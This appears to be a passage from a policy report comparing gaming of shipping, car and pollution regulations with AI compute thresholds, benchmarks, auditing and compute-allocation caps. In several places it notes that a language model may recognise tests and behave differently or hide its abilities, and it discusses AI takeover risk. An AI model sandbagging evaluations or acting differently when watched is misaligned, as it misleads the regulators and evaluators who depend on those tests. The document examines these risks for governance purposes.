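|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CII | Fuel for extra miles, less for swapping ships | More CO2 | Owners, with customers and ports | Fuel and distance records | Slow |
| EEXI | A stop screw or a software setting | Little at present speeds | Owners and designers | Technical papers, seals and override logs | Slow |
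| Training compute | Much ability for a large cut, little just below a threshold | The regulator misses a capable model | Developers | Developers' or data centres' records | Fast |
| Chip limits | Redesign and lost performance | China gets more computing power than the rule intended | Chipmakers | Published specifications and tests | Fairly fast |
| Benchmark scores | Often just a choice of setup or result | A dangerous model goes without safeguards | Mostly developers | Repeat tests, if outsiders have access | Fast |

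The EEXI and benchmark scores are both easy to game, but with very different consequences. An unnecessary engine cap mainly makes the official figures look too good. A misleadingly low score on a test of dangerous abilities could lead a company to release a model without the safeguards it needs.

Heim and Koessler similarly argue that a developer might be able to adjust a model's benchmark score without making the model much less capable, and that this is harder to do with training compute. Benchmark scores thus reflect risk better than training compute but are easier to game, which is a reason to use both.

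### Where the comparison with shipping fails

The CII is a ratio, so an owner can improve it by adding miles. This detour problem has no direct equivalent for compute thresholds, because training compute is a total and running more operations can't lower it. A developer can only lower it by leaving operations out of the count or by getting the same ability with fewer of them. The detour problem would return if a rule limited the share of a company's computing used for some purpose.

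Firms may also have more at stake with AI thresholds. A bad CII grade leads to a corrective plan, while an AI trigger might delay a product that provides much of a company's revenue. In the model, gaming equals b/k, so a reward ten times larger produces ten times as much gaming. The lack of documented detours at sea is therefore weak evidence that AI developers wouldn't game their thresholds. Nvidia's response to the chip export limits is a better guide, because a great deal of money depended on those limits and the company had a new product within weeks.

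A language model may also recognise a test and behave differently, whereas a ship's hull has the same drag whether or not an inspector is on board. Repeating a test honestly is a good check on a ship's papers or a taped-up car, but a much weaker one on such a model.

The largest difference is in how harm adds up. A proxy that is right on average can be good enough for a fleet of ships but not for AI. If the IMO's rules miss 5% of the emissions they should have prevented, roughly 5% of the climate benefit is lost. But if a trigger catches 95% of dangerous AI models and developers build 20 dangerous ones, the chance of missing at least one is 64%, and a single miss might do a great deal of damage.

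AI is easier to regulate than shipping in one respect, because there are only a few leading AI developers but tens of thousands of large ships. A regulator could therefore examine each developer closely instead of relying on statistics.

### Using a crude measure only as a filter

Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which more training compute correlates with better text prediction, better prediction with greater ability, and greater ability with greater risk. Each of these correlations is loose. If each were 0.8 and compute were related to risk only through this chain, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5.

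They conclude that cruder measures should trigger lighter, more provisional duties. For example, a developer whose model crossed a compute threshold would take a few precautions but could drop any that later tests showed to be unnecessary. Regulators in other fields already use a crude first filter. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and assesses the ecological risk in detail only if it does.

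Lighter duties also give developers less reason to game the threshold. The evidence for this option is mostly argument and precedent, but it costs little to administer. The filter misses dangerous models below the threshold, and it applies only once, at training. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every existing regime it reviewed bases its duties on training compute and that none attaches a duty to the compute a model uses afterwards. It still describes the thresholds as useful for a first screening.

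### Gradual duties

The evidence for replacing notches with gradual duties comes mainly from cars. Carmakers added weight to their cars to reach Japan's notches, but cars barely got heavier under Europe's smooth limit.

Suppose an AI developer owes 100 days of outside testing once a model exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If it planned to use 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, it could avoid all 100 days by cutting its plans by a tenth. If it instead owed one day for every 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP above the threshold, it would owe ten days, and the cut would hardly be worth making. But the regulator would then get much less testing of models just above the threshold, so it would have to start the scale lower and deal with more companies. Some decisions, such as whether to release a model, are also hard to make gradual, though a company can begin with a small group of customers.

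### Updates and discretion

If better methods keep having the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, a threshold left unchanged for three years will miss models as capable as those that needed up to 16 times the threshold's compute when it was set. Yearly updates would limit that factor to about 2.5. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the researcher Sara Hooker's view that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

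A regulator could revise the threshold by hand or let it move automatically. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold tied to the model with the most training compute at the time, or set at a tenth of that model's total. An automatic threshold would save the regulator work, but one company's very large training run would loosen the rule for everyone else. *Frontier AI Auditing* instead defines frontier AI by performance, as systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. That definition stays current as algorithms improve, but it depends on test scores.

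*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that regulators keep a compute threshold and use tests of dangerous abilities to decide where to set it. It argues that the tests shouldn't be the main trigger because they can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. For example, if models trained with 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP began to pass a test of hacking skills, the regulator would move the threshold below that. A developer could then gain less by distorting its own model's result, since the threshold would depend on many models.

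Faster algorithms don't always require a lower threshold. Heim and Koessler treat the rate of algorithmic improvement as an upper limit on how fast the threshold needs to fall, because society may also get better at defending itself. Each update also gives companies another chance to lobby, as European carmakers did over the corrections for plug-in hybrids. A fixed schedule for updates at least prevents the regulator from doing nothing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* adds that regulators should be able to change the metric as well as the threshold's value.

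Regulators can use discretion to cover cases that arise between updates to a threshold. The European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold, and a scientific panel can send it formal alerts about models that fall outside the numerical criteria. This reduces the benefit of stopping just under the threshold. But it also makes companies less certain about what the law requires, and officials need the expertise to choose well. They can also use discretion to relax a rule, as the American government did for Nvidia's H200.

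A regulator also shouldn't leave this judgement to the companies. The California report warns, based on an earlier AI law in New York, that a rule may achieve little if each firm alone decides whether the rule covers it.

### Pairing measures

A second measure helps most when the easiest way to game the first makes the second worse. For example, sailing extra miles empty improves a ship's AER but worsens its EEOI, so an owner who had to meet limits on both couldn't game the AER that way.

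How a rule combines its measures matters as much as which measures it uses. The 2022 chip rule covered only chips that reached both of its limits, so Nvidia escaped it by lowering one number. Suppose each of two AI tests catches 80% of dangerous models, and their errors are independent. Safeguards cover 96% of dangerous models if they apply when a model triggers either test, but only 64% if it must trigger both. The either-test rule also produces more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 10% of harmless models, that rule flags 19% of them.

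In practice, the errors of two tests are rarely independent. If a developer runs both tests itself, or a model hides its abilities on both, the second test may add almost nothing. Training compute and an outside evaluation of the finished model would make a better pair, because different people would hold the evidence.

### Unannounced tests

Monitoring on a fixed schedule lets people prepare for it. Under the US Clean Air Act, some air quality monitors ran only once every six days. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to compare monitored and unmonitored days, and found that the air was significantly worse on unmonitored days. The difference was largest when pollution was high and a city risked breaking the standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the temporary cuts in pollution.

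This is strong evidence that a predictable test can produce a good result that holds only on the day of the test. An AI evaluator could vary the date and keep the questions secret, though it would have to write new questions as old ones leaked. The questions would also have to closely resemble ordinary work, because the model might recognize a test even when the company had no warning of it.

Outsiders also need permission to test. According to the California report, companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, and researchers who break them risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection for such work.

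### Measurement in use

Fuel meters in cars gave regulators better evidence than any other check compared here. They also revealed gaps between test results and real driving that more honest laboratory testing would not have closed, as with plug-in hybrids.

AI has no equivalent of litres per 100 kilometres. The closest thing is an incident-reporting system that requires developers to report serious harm and lets users do so. The California report favours such a system partly because regulators wouldn't have to list every possible danger in advance. It suggests starting with a narrow set of harms, so that minor reports don't make the important ones hard to find.

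Companies may not report everything. The California report notes evidence of low compliance even where reporting bad reactions to vaccines is mandatory, and cites the confidential system that American aviation uses to encourage reports. Developers also can't monitor open models once other people have downloaded them. Reporting can be expensive too, and the US cybersecurity agency expects a comparable system for cyber incidents to cost billions of dollars over ten years.

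Incident records should work well for frequent, moderate harms. They can't replace testing before release for rare catastrophes, because the first useful record might be of the catastrophe itself.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best experiment on auditing comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial run with the state regulator at 473 plants. Independent technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.

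Under the existing system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate standard when 59% did, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. Plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors probably did not take them.

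For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, rechecked 20% of readings without notice, and in the second year linked the auditors' pay to their accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%. The plants then reduced their pollution, especially the dirtiest ones, which faced the harshest penalties. Some auditors worked for both groups of plants at the same time and reported more honestly in the reformed group, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring better people.

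Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they can't tell how much each contributed. The false readings were also fraud, which an audit can catch by repeating a measurement. To catch gaming, an auditor must be free to look beyond the official measure, for example at a developer's original training plans.

The lesson about incentives probably still applies to AI. Anthropic didn't use its right to redact METR's review of its risk report, but another company might. A regulator could choose the evaluator and pay it from a levy on developers. But the pool of evaluators is still small, so a regulator assigning them at random would have fewer to choose from than in Gujarat.

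Auditors also need rules for what to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier) proposes seven principles meant to reduce gaming without discouraging developers from reducing risks. If computation used to make a model safer counts towards a threshold, a developer close to that threshold has a reason to do less safety work.

### Audited compute disclosures

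In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. That November, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) combined several of the options above. Lifland argued that companies should first report how they use their computing power and have outsiders check the reports. An auditor would have to confirm that the computing it could see matched the report and that the company had no other computing.

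*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) details how a company could report what it uses its chips for. The company would log every job on its chips and classify each one by whether it helped make AI more capable. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of a random sample of the projects it had classed as unrelated to capabilities. A third party would verify the report.

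In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company uses 64% of its computing for research and development that makes AI more capable and 19% to serve customers. They would cap the research and development share at 15%. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly speeding up its own improvement) by a year. They think this delay most likely isn't enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they say governments should use the year to agree on something more durable.

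Larsen and Dean published the rule together with an analysis of how companies might get around it, which is unusual. They conclude that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to evade it. They worry most about computing outside the audited systems and work that a company puts in the wrong category. They note that both can happen without deliberate deception, since a company can gradually settle on whichever interpretation suits it. They think an auditor could limit the error to about 6% with further measures.

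Even that error could matter. If it means 6% of all the company's computing, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. Larsen and Dean also say that they are not very confident in any particular detail and that they published quickly because they consider the matter urgent.

The cap is a ratio, so it has some of the CII's weakness. A company that doubled its total computing could double its capabilities research and still report 15%. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a company that cut the share from 64% to 15% would be doing nearly as much of this research as before within a year. This isn't gaming if the company would have bought the chips anyway, but a cap on the amount, or a share that fell on a schedule, would hold back capabilities research for longer.

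Publishing the weaknesses early gives regulators a chance to fix them before anyone has money at stake, though they may not take it. Wang and colleagues published their proof about the CII before the IMO had settled on a formula, and the IMO still chose a ratio.

Requiring companies to use only models that are several months old for their own AI research could cover some of what the cap misses. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate the cap as about as good as this delay or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because the cap would slow progress immediately and the delay would have more effect later. The auditor would still need to know where all the computing is, since a company could break either rule on chips the auditor had never seen.
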